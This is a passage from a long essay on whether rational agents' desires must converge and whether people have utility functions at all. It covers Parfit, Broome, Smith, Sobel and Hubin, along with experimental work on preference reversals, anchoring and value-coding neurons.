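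Lewis admitted that desire by necessity was a kind of anti-Humeanism, but not the kind he had set out to discuss. His opponents thought that people's beliefs about what is good guide their desires. Under desire by necessity, a rational agent's desires depend on V*, even if the agent has never thought about goodness or has mistaken beliefs about it. A defender could try to reconnect desires to beliefs about goodness by including facts about value in each possibility. Even then, two people who agree about all the ordinary facts can have different credences about whether, say, an opulent life is better than a scholarly one, and so can want different lives. They would be certain to agree only if reason also settled what they should believe about value.

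Decision theory allows desire by necessity, but gives no reason to believe it. It equally allows everyone to have a different V*, or everyone to share the values of Hume's man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Even if everyone had the same V*, their aims might still conflict. Lewis thought that the most specific possibilities might be egocentric, meaning they include facts about which person in the world one is. If so, V* could assign a high value to "I get 7 units" for every rational agent, and the two copies of Skalse's program could both have the values that reason requires and still fight over the pile.

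## Whether ideal reasoning would make desires agree, from 1984

If every rational agent necessarily wants certain things, there ought to be people who reason consistently from true beliefs and are still irrational in what they want. Philosophers have looked for clear examples. They have also asked whether people would come to want the same things if they all reasoned as well as possible, however different their desires were at the start.

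### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But before then he would rather face agony next Tuesday than slight pain next Wednesday, although he knows how much the agony will hurt.

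His preferences are consistent with decision theory. Suppose the agony has a size of 100 and the slight pain a size of 1, and let his utility be minus the pain he will suffer on days other than Tuesday. The agony, which will come on a Tuesday, then has a utility of 0 and the slight pain a utility of −1, and he can maximise this function as consistently as anyone else can maximise theirs. Parfit still thinks he is irrational. According to Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991), Parfit argues that the agony's timing is no reason to prefer it, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

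Hubin replies that a concern can be arbitrary only from some point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be arbitrary from the point of view of morality, but not from that of prudence. Even if the man's treatment of Tuesdays looks arbitrary from everyone's point of view but his own, Parfit would still have to show that reason requires him to adopt one of the others. Hubin also doubts that the rest of us can do what Parfit asks of the man. We can't give a reason for our basic wish to avoid pain on every day of the week, because basic desires don't rest on further reasons. We could say that agony hurts just as much on a Tuesday, but this matters only to someone who already cares how much Tuesday's pains will hurt.

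Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, arguing that a fully coherent agent of this kind would be strange but not irrational. If the man begins to care about Tuesday as soon as it starts, he will regret having booked an agonising operation for that day. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that his earlier and later stages would then conflict with each other. So people who call him irrational may be objecting that he works against himself. Someone who stayed unmoved all through Tuesday would have no such conflict, but is harder to imagine, because agony seems to involve wanting it to stop.

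Hubin discusses another example, which Richard Norman took from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone wants a saucer of mud, but not because it is useful, beautiful or a reminder of home. Norman calls such a desire unintelligible and therefore irrational. Hubin agrees that we would not understand the person, but thinks we can conclude little from this about whether they have a reason to get the mud. If a desire is unintelligible whenever nothing further supports it, the desire to avoid pain is unintelligible too. We find it easier to understand only because nearly everyone has it.

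Parfit's example is more persuasive than Norman's because most people feel sure that the man should avoid the agony. But the argument depends on the premise that pain on a future Tuesday is worth avoiding whether or not he cares about it, and a Humean denies that.

### Maurice's holiday

A case in John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) raises a difficulty within decision theory for the standard reply. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

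These preferences seem to go in a circle. But Maurice can say that there are two ways of staying at home, and that only one of them is cowardly. His ranking is then:

1. staying at home, having turned down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home, having turned down mountaineering.

This ranking is transitive and explains all three of his choices. But suppose we do the same for every outcome, always including the option the person turned down.

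| Choice | What Maurice takes (utility 1) | What he leaves (utility 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome instead of mountaineering | Mountaineering instead of Rome |
| Home or Rome | Home instead of Rome | Rome instead of home |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering instead of home | Home instead of mountaineering |

Each outcome now occurs in only one choice, so his choices can't form a circle. The method works for any number of options. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1) outcomes, two for each pair. A utility function that assigns 1 to each outcome someone takes and 0 to each outcome they leave fits any choices they make. Without a limit on redescription, transitivity does not rule out any pattern of choices between pairs.

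Broome limits how finely outcomes can be divided by counting two as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule lets Maurice distinguish his two ways of staying at home, because people can reasonably care about cowardice. Suppose Owen makes the same three choices as Maurice, but only because he likes turning down places that begin with R. Broome could say that reason requires Owen to be indifferent between his two ways of staying at home. They would then count as one outcome, and his preferences would be circular. But that requirement restricts what people may care about. Broome concludes that Humeans can't accept the axioms as requirements of reason while rejecting every other constraint on preference, because the axioms have no force without some such constraint. If reason also requires indifference between equal pains on different days, Parfit's man breaks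 that requirement.

A Humean can answer that Maurice's own concerns determine which differences matter. If he minds being a coward, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes for him. If he doesn't care what he turned down and still chooses in a circle, he violates transitivity. This answer assumes that a preference is more than a pattern in someone's choices, because nobody could offer Maurice a choice between the two ways of staying at home. To find out which he prefers, we would have to ask him or notice whether he is ashamed.

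The answer keeps the axiom from being empty, but Humeans who give it must accept that Owen is rational if he really cares about the letter R. Those who find this absurd have accepted a substantive standard, though it may be a very weak one. Two people can agree that first letters don't matter and still rank Rome and the mountains in opposite orders.

### Williams on sound deliberation

Some philosophers ask which desires would survive better thinking, rather than condemning particular desires. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is irrational if it would disappear once the person had repeatedly and vividly imagined all the relevant facts. Hubin objects with the example of someone who wants tripe for dinner. Vividly imagining where tripe comes from might destroy their appetite, but perhaps only because they are squeamish. Hubin thinks the important question is whether a desire should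 survive the facts, which Brandt's test does not settle.

Bernard Williams gave a more influential account of good deliberation in *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). According to Michael Smith's summary, a fully rational deliberator has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. In Hubin's example, a friend wants only to make money and plans to buy shares in a company that is about to crash. She has no reason to buy them, whatever she believes, because the purchase would not get her what she wants.

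Deliberating correctly includes more than finding means to an end. People may have to imagine what an option would be like or, if they want entertainment, work out what would count as an entertaining evening. But Williams doesn't specify what anyone must want at the end. If Ruth starts out wanting company and Owen starts out wanting quiet, both can deliberate perfectly about a free evening, and Ruth may still have reason to go to a party while Owen has reason to stay at home. If no sound deliberation would lead a cruel man to care about his victims, on this account he has no reason to stop hurting them.

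### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

Michael Smith accepted most of Williams's account in *The Moral Problem* (1994) but came to a very different conclusion. His retrospective, *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), describes the problem as a conflict between three claims: moral judgements seem to be about objective facts, they seem to be necessarily connected with motivation, and, if Hume is right, motivation requires a desire as well as a belief. Smith's solution was that a judgement about what is desirable is a belief about what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Such a belief could be objectively true and still bear on motivation.

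This makes morality objective only if it doesn't matter whose fully rational desires we consider. Smith therefore claimed that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He also thought we could have some confidence that they would.

Smith added to Williams's conditions by requiring that a fully rational agent also be free of depression and similar disturbances, and try to make their desires coherent and unified. This search for coherence resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. For example, people who want only their friends to flourish may look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none, and come to want everyone to flourish. Smith could not make this desire a requirement of rationality,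 because rational people would then agree by definition.

The agreement also has to extend to every possible rational agent. Smith points out that if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would agree, but people in another possible world might all want something else. The agreement among those alive would then be a coincidence rather than a result of reasoning.

### What kind of agreement Smith needs

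Differences in taste are an obvious objection to the claim that ideal reasoning would make desires agree. Smith prefers beer to wine, and better reasoning seems unlikely to change that. He replies that people's preferences are part of their circumstances. If the local wine bar sells very good wine, someone who prefers wine has a reason to go there, and Smith can agree that he would have the same reason if he preferred wine. So two people can go to different bars while agreeing about what to do in each other's circumstances.

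In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) thinks that this deals with tastes as well as the Humean view does, although he had considered the treatment of tastes one of that view's clearest advantages. But he shows that Smith needs much more agreement than the example suggests.

If everyone accepted the Humean account of reasons, they would all agree that wine drinkers have reason to go to the wine bar, and perhaps that some cruel people have reason to be cruel. But they could agree about every person's reasons and still want entirely different things. Smith needs people to share desires, specifically self-locating ones, as they would if everyone wanted only their own pleasure.

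The agreement must also be specific enough to matter. Sobel distinguishes "thick" objects of desire, such as listening to the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, from "thin" ones, such as listening to music. Even if all rational agents want to live a good life or to avoid mistakes, they could still disagree about almost every aspect of how to live. Unless Smith says in advance how specific the shared desires will be, he can answer each apparent disagreement by describing those desires more vaguely.

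Sobel borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. We can treat a taste, such as one for wine, as part of someone's circumstances, because people are generally happy to indulge whatever tastes they have. This doesn't work for an ideal, which is also about what to do in circumstances where one no longer holds it.

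If rational people treated all their preferences as tastes, they could agree that everyone should satisfy their own preferences, but this would be a Humean agreement. The agreement Smith wants requires them to classify the same preferences as tastes and to share the same ideals, including ideals that have nothing to do with morality. For example, Ruth might want to dress fashionably even in circumstances where she had stopped caring about fashion, while thinking that Owen is neither immoral nor irrational to wear what he likes. Sobel argues that ideal reasoning would have to either eliminate such ideals or show Ruth that reason requires everyone to share hers.

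People who share all their self-locating desires can still want incompatible things, as the two copies of one program do. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith imagines a parent on a beach who saves their own drowning child instead of two strangers, and thinks that anyone in the parent's position would have the same reason. In *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View* (2024), Nathan Howard adds another parent, whose child is also drowning, and leaves only one life preserver. If both parents have good reasons, and reasons correspond to what is desirable for everyone, it seems that each child's rescue must be more desirable than the other's. Howard tries to avoid this contradiction by saying that the aim each parent would express as "saving my child" is especially valuable, and that only that parent can adopt it. Everyone can then agree about the value of both aims, although both parents will still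 reach for the same life preserver.

### Whether reasons depend on agreement

Smith argued that if reasons were relative to each person's desires, people who seemed to disagree about reasons would be talking about different things. When Ruth said "there is a reason to go to the concert", she would mean a reason for her, and when Owen denied it, he would mean a reason for him. Sobel replies that Ruth and Owen can discuss the same person's reasons. For a Humean, to ask whether Ruth has a reason to go is to ask what she would want after deliberating properly. That is a question of fact, like the effects of red wine on the body, and either of them may get it wrong. Sobel allows that Humeans may be unable to defend the idea of reasons that apply to all agents just because they are rational, but they don't have to give up reasons altogether.

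Smith's other argument was that without convergence, people's reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which he called "an entirely arbitrary matter". Sobel replies that if Smith meant that people could not take such desires seriously, the existence of sincere Humeans proves him wrong. If Smith meant that such desires can't really give people reasons, he was assuming what he needed to prove. Sobel sees nothing wrong with saying that his liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, even though he could be rational without liking it.

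Sobel's reply seems right, especially because Smith's account implies that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no reasons at all, and nobody has a reason to avoid pain. It is much easier to believe that people have a reason to avoid pain than that this reason depends on whether every possible rational being would agree about everything else. Sobel suggests a weaker requirement, on which a person has a particular reason only if rational agents would converge on the desire behind it. He rejects this too, because his liking for chocolate would be enough by itself to give him a reason to eat it.

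### Whether ideal reasoners would agree

Dalsotto (2018), in *Is convergence in desires possible?*, sets out Smith's historical evidence for convergence. People who argue about morality tend to reach agreement, and Smith thought this was because they gradually discover moral truths that are far from obvious. They already share concepts such as courage and brutality, which require considerable agreement about right and wrong. They have also settled some disputes that once looked hopeless, and in his view others persist only because people have not discussed them freely and rationally.

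Sobel points out that people also come to agree for worse reasons. They may rely on mistaken arguments, share a moral education, or be won over by someone persuasive, and those who would object may be in no position to do so. Smith would need many cases in which facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree. He also quoted with approval Parfit's remark that ethics without religion is still at an early stage. Sobel thinks this weakens the historical argument, because much past moral agreement depended on religion.

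In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) asks whether anything in Smith's procedure would produce agreement. He allows that learning facts can change even a basic desire. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may try to lose that desire after learning how much it frightens their family. But this happens because they also care about their family. If one person has a basic desire for others to flourish and another has a basic desire for them to suffer, Hubin sees no reason why information and a search for coherence should make their desires agree.

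Coherence is also less obviously a virtue in desires than in beliefs. Hubin imagines wanting to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make his desires more uniform by wanting all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to see what mistake this would correct.

Reasoning may even make people's desires diverge further. Suppose Ruth wants slightly more progressive taxes than Owen does. As they learn more and try to unify their views, she may become a radical egalitarian while he comes to favour as little government as possible. And if one set of desires can be unified in two equally good ways, two people who start with the same desires might end up with different ones without either making an error.

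If real people did converge, human nature might explain it better than reason does. Gibbard suggests, for example, that people tend to adjust their values to those of the people around them. Hubin's criticism removes most of the reason for expecting ideal agents to agree, though it doesn't prove that they would disagree, since nobody can run Smith's procedure to the end.

Smith now accepts that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon, after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each makes his own views as coherent as possible and considers everything the other says. Shinger still ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon still thinks that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. If ideal reasoners would agree, at least one of the two must have started from bad premises. But Smith could not say which premises were bad without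 first knowing what is desirable, and his account was supposed to explain what is desirable in terms of what ideal reasoners would want. He had blamed lasting disagreement on groupthink and intellectual arrogance, but now thinks he could not identify either without assuming what ideal reasoners would conclude.

### Doubts about the fully informed adviser

Other critics question whether a fully informed person is the right standard, or even a possible one. Frank Jackson (2024) describes a doctor choosing between three drugs. Drug B will almost certainly cure her patient partly. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and as far as she knows, each is equally likely to be the cure. The cure is in fact A, so an adviser who knew everything would want her to give A, but Jackson thinks she ought to give B. If a full cure has a value of 10, a partial cure 7 and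 death −100, the expected value of A, given what she knows, is (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 100) = −45.

Smith can answer that the adviser's desires determine how good each outcome is, and that the doctor should combine these values with her own probabilities. This is ordinary expected utility theory with the adviser's utilities. It resolves the doctor's case but leaves open whether two people's advisers would have the same utilities.

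Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that the adviser could not exist.

1. If someone is already certain what they will do, and not because they have deliberated about it, they can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is already certain about everything it will do.
4. So no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

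Smith might reply that his adviser needs to know only the relevant facts. But Baker points out that knowing what one will do can affect how one deliberates, so calling it irrelevant would beg the question. If Baker is right, it makes no sense to ask what all perfectly rational, omniscient agents would want. We could still ask whether people would agree as they became better informed, but they might agree more at one stage and less at the next, and there would be no final stage to settle the matter.

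### The argument from the nature of agency

Smith now thinks he can derive some shared desires from what it is to be an agent. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of what they do. Smith thinks we can rank agents in a similar way, because being an agent involves forming beliefs about how to achieve one's ends and acting on them. The best agents would reliably do what they have most reason to do, both in their actual circumstances and in others they might have faced.

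1. If a Humean is right about reasons, even an ideal agent's success is fragile. What it wants today may lead it to destroy its chances of getting what it will want tomorrow, and other agents may get in its way.
2. Its success would be more secure if every ideal agent had two further desires. One is for all agents to have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, unless that person is interfering with others.
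3. Other things being equal, a theory of reasons is better if ideal agents succeed more securely according to it.
4. So we should accept a theory on which all ideal agents have these two desires, and on which anyone who lacks them is open to criticism.

This would give Smith a reason to criticise Parfit's man. By scheduling agony for Tuesday, the man interferes with what he will want when Tuesday comes. The criticism would not apply to someone who remained indifferent throughout Tuesday.

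Smith now claims much less convergence than he did in 1994. Ideal agents all want to help others and not to interfere, but may otherwise want quite different things. He says he was wrong to worry that these other desires are arbitrary, because their arbitrariness leaves people free to decide how to live. This view is closer to Kant's constraints on how people may pursue their ends than to the shared-preference thesis. It also leaves open how much weight each of the two shared desires should have. If Ruth could help a stranger only by taking Owen's umbrella, two ideal agents might disagree about whether she should. Smith suggests that people could settle such questions by agreeing on social rules.

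The weakest step seems to be the third. A theory of reasons is supposed to tell us what reasons people have, and it isn't clear why making ideal agents more successful would make the theory more likely to be true. If a theory said that people only have reason to do what they are going to do anyway, they would always succeed in doing what they had reason to do, but this hardly supports the theory. Smith says his theory is as economical as the Humean one, and that greater security therefore counts in its favour. He leaves the argument that it is the best theory overall for another occasion.

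Another problem is that Owen's desires can benefit Ruth without making him a better agent. Ruth is more likely to get what she wants if Owen desires not to interfere with her, so she would like him to have that desire, but he might pursue his own ends very successfully without it. Smith connects the two by stipulating that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents. A Humean can reasonably ask why Owen's quality as an agent should depend on how well he suits his neighbours.

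David Enoch raised a more general objection to arguments of this kind in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Owen is told that agents necessarily have certain aims. He could reply that he is content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without those aims, and ask why he should be an agent instead. Defenders often answer that he can't ask for a reason without already being an agent. This may be true, but in Smith's theory someone can lack the two desires and still be an agent, though a less than ideal one. Owen could ask his question as that kind of agent, and Smith would still need to give him a reason to become a better one.

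## Whether people have utility functions, and what these describe

Smith and his critics disagreed about where ideal reasoning would lead people, but both assumed that people start with fairly definite desires. The standard reply, that people should choose well given their utility functions, rests on a similar assumption. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees such a function only for agents who satisfy its axioms. Psychologists tested whether people satisfy them and found that what someone seems to prefer can depend on how they are asked.

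### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on another

Suppose Ruth can play one of two bets. The safer bet gives her a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gives her a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. If Ruth has a utility function, she should want more money to give up the bet she would rather play than to give up the other.

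Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, suspected that people attend more to the chances when choosing between bets and more to the prizes when pricing one. They asked 173 students to choose from pairs like Ruth's. About an hour later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 asked a higher price for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Most never described a preference as "slight", so they had not been close to indifferent.

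In a second experiment, participants gave buying prices instead. In a third, 14 students made every decision three times and then played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. The percentages below are calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the safer bet, then priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, then priced the safer one higher |
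|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness would produce some reversals, but it doesn't easily explain these. Suppose a proportion p of answers come from a true preference for the safer bet, and people sometimes slip at random, both when choosing and when pricing. Let a be the proportion of cases in which someone favours the safer bet both times, d the proportion in which they favour the riskier one both times, and b and c the proportions for the two kinds of reversal. Then

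p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

The left side can't exceed 0.25, whatever p is. The right side is about 0.29 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. So no single preference combined with random slips of this kind fits the answers.

Lichtenstein and Slovic include a transcript of one student's reversal in the third experiment. Three times out of three, he chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points (otherwise losing 100) over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 (otherwise losing 150). But his final prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. If he would also pay these prices, an experimenter could sell him the second bet for 550, exchange it for the first, which he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points.

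The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt. A defender of the standard reply could say that the nine students had underlying preferences and were correcting mistakes. But the interviewers pressed harder the longer a student resisted, so some may have been deciding what they preferred for the first time, or just giving in.

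The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics, and describe them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They paid only some participants according to their decisions. When participants chose the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time with imaginary stakes and 70% of the time with real ones. But fewer people chose the safer bet for real money, so these reversals made up about a quarter of all decisions with or without real money.

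Other researchers have found reversals outside the laboratory and in decisions that don't involve gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people to compare a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. People gave effectiveness more priority when they had to adjust one treatment to match the other than when they chose between the two or rated them.

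### What causes the reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, but not far enough. A prize of $16 needs a large adjustment and a prize of $4 hardly any, so the riskier bet is overpriced. In the first experiment, students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their average winnings and the safer bets 7 cents below. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, also supported this explanation. When the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer bet's by a larger amount, more people put a higher price on the riskier bet, but the gap between the prizes did not affect how many chose it. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

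The details of this explanation may be wrong. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025) finds no evidence that people adjust in one direction from a starting number and recommends discarding the current version of that theory. This does not undermine the evidence for reversals or the finding that prizes influence prices more than choices. Collins and James (2015) argue that the way people respond and randomness in their choices together explain reversals.

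Economists have also questioned whether the prices reflect how much the students valued the bets. In the experiment with real money, a roulette wheel determined an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter paid the amount offered. Otherwise the student played the bet. This procedure is meant to encourage honesty, because a student who named too high a price might miss a good offer, and one who named too low a price might have to accept a bad one. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that this reasoning relies on the independence axiom. Someone who violates the axiom might have definite preferences and still name a misleading price. The objection is fair for experiments that use this procedure, but it doesn't explain the result of the first experiment, in which nobody expected an offer. And someone who violates the axiom would still lack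 the kind of utility function that the standard reply usually assumes.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Even people whose preferences look orderly may have formed them only recently. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, students said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

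The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination "coherent arbitrariness". They suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single price. Someone whose range for an ordinary wine is $5 to $30 might or might not buy it for $25. If they say yes, they will then offer more than $25 for a better wine, because they remember their first answer and want later ones to be consistent with it.

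The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth to them. To rule out this explanation, the researchers played people an annoying noise and asked how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. In one experiment, 90 students first said whether they would listen to it for a sum based on three digits of their social security number. Students with numbers above the median then asked for $5.76 on average, and the others for $3.55. Both groups wanted more for longer noises.

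The order of the questions mattered too. Students who priced a ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16, but students who had already priced two shorter noises asked for $7.15. Experience did not remove the influence of the starting number. In an auction, the bids moved closer together, but towards a price that still depended on the number the bidders had seen.

The students also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their social security numbers had no detectable effect on this ranking. So they may have known how unpleasant the noise was compared with other annoyances, and been unsure only how to convert this into money. If so, part of their preference ordering existed before anyone asked, but not the part connecting noise to money. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers go further, reporting three studies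 in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

The effect of arbitrary numbers is probably smaller than these experiments suggest, at least for ordinary goods. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried to repeat the work and found very weak effects on the prices of goods and none on the prices of lotteries (quoted in Collins, *Replicating anchoring effects*). Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), who analysed 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics*, note that the early ones found strong, consistent effects and the later ones weaker, less consistent effects. Small samples may be partly responsible, since a small study detects an effect only if it happens to measure a large one. *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (Li, Weigel and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluates the size of the effects in light of this problem.

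It is also unclear how far choosing something changes a person's preferences. *Does choice change preferences* describes a large experiment that in effect randomised people's first choices between lotteries, and found no sign that choosing a lottery made them prefer it. This doesn't directly contradict Ariely and colleagues, who were studying prices, but it makes their account of how preferences form less likely to be true of all preferences.

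Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say most researchers take the middle position that consumers construct their preferences when a kind of product is new to them. That seems the most reasonable conclusion from these results. Ruth has probably known for years that she prefers tea to coffee, but she may not know how much she would pay for a cordless trackball until somebody asks.

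### How consistent people are

Economists can measure how close someone's choices come to fitting a utility function. Suppose that on Monday tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, and Owen spends £24 on 6 packets of tea and 9 of coffee. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he spends £24 on 9 packets of tea and 6 of coffee. Each day he could have bought the other day's basket for £21 and had £3 left over. If he likes having more of both drinks, no single ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

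The inconsistency is fairly small, though. It disappears if we take Owen's choices to reveal a preference only over baskets costing less than 87.5% (21/24) of what he spent. His consistency index is therefore 0.875, while someone whose choices fit a ranking perfectly would score 1.

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues used this index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch population. Participants each made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that both were equally likely to be the one. The average score was 0.881, far higher than random choices would produce. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences.

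This suggests that a utility function describes most people's choices of this kind fairly well. It is less clear that the score measures a lasting trait. Nitsch (2022) found that such measurements have low reliability, and confirmed this in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants. The people who score highest on one occasion often don't on another. This may be partly because most people score near the top, so a few slips can change their rank.

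A high score also doesn't show that someone had a utility function before the experiment started. As Ariely and colleagues point out, people who remembered all their earlier choices and wanted to be transitive would never violate transitivity, even if their first choice had been arbitrary. They also cite Gary Becker's 1962 observation that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good on average when its price rose. So orderly behaviour in a market is weak evidence that people's preferences are orderly.

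### Neurons that follow value

If brains contained something like a utility function, we might be able to find it without relying on choices alone. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for one in monkeys in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006). They offered each monkey different amounts of two juices and worked out an exchange rate from its choices. For example, a monkey might be indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. They then recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes.

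Some of these neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others in proportion to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. In this example, a neuron of the second kind would respond about equally to one drop of grape juice and three of apple. The responses did not depend on the side of the screen where an offer appeared or the direction the monkey had to look to accept it, so the neurons were not just preparing a movement.

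Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that no part of the brain, including this region, needs to store values. An animal could learn directly which action to take in each situation, or compare options one feature at a time, without giving each option a number. Its choices might still look as if it were maximising something. Neurons whose activity rises with value might be responding to something else that rises with it, such as the animal's level of attention. Padoa-Schioppa's group reported in 2020 that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias monkeys' choices. This makes it more likely that the activity helps cause choices, but not that it represents values rather than, say, the expected taste of the juice.

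If Padoa-Schioppa and Assad are right, their monkeys have something in their heads that corresponds to a utility function for juice, and the same may be true of people. However, each monkey had its own exchange rate between juices. We could learn from the neurons how much a monkey wants grape juice, but this wouldn't give that monkey, or any other, a reason to want more or less.

### Utility as a summary of choices

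The economist Paul Samuelson hoped to avoid the question of what happens in people's heads. In 1938 he proposed basing the theory of the consumer on observable choices instead of unobservable preferences. His approach became known as revealed preference theory. It is a form of behaviourism that takes preferences to be patterns in choices.

The theory relies on a theorem that Hausman explains in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Suppose someone chooses something from every set of options, and their choices obey the weak axiom of revealed preference: if they ever choose x when y is available, they never choose y when x is available unless they would also be willing to choose x. Let xRy mean that they choose x from some set that includes y. Then R is complete and transitive.

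1. They choose something from the set {x, y}, so either xRy or yRx. R is therefore complete.
2. Suppose xRy and yRz, and consider what they choose from {x, y, z}. If they choose z, the axiom says they also choose y, because yRz.
3. If they choose y, they also choose x, because xRy.
4. So they choose x in any case. Since z was available, xRz, and R is transitive.

R ranks the options exactly as a preference ordering would, and the proof doesn't explain why the person chooses as they do. The best argument for behaviourism is that economists can use a utility function without taking sides about psychology. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer conclude that findings about the brain can't refute economic models, because the models contain no claims about the brain. In a passage that Hausman quotes, they write that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility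 maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". If they are right, Hayden and Niv could be correct about neurons without affecting economics.

Hausman objects that choices can't define preferences, because they also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although he could have waited for her to wake and eloped with her. If choices defined preferences, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet. Economists also need to consider people's preferences between outcomes they can't choose between. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then decides whether to accept. To predict whether Darcy will propose, a game theorist has to know how much he wants her to accept, but Darcy can't choose her answer.

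Behaviourists can say that Darcy prefers whatever he would choose if he could. But nobody can observe that hypothetical choice either, and predicting it again requires knowing what he believes. In a qualified defence of the theory, Johanna Thoma suggests that economists could describe options as the chooser sees them. Romeo would then be choosing death over life without Juliet, which seems right. Hausman replies that we could no longer tell what someone had chosen just by watching them, although the theory's original point was to observe choices directly.

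Thoma's version may still suit economists who care only about predicting what large groups will buy, but it is less useful for deciding what a rational agent should want. If a utility function only summarises choices, asking whether Ruth and Owen should have the same one is just asking whether they should choose alike. When Owen leaves his umbrella at home and Ruth takes hers, he has, on this view, no further attitude about rain that could be correct or mistaken. A defender of the shared-preference thesis could still argue that he ought to take the umbrella, but would need a theory of how people ought to act, because his choice would be the only thing to criticise.

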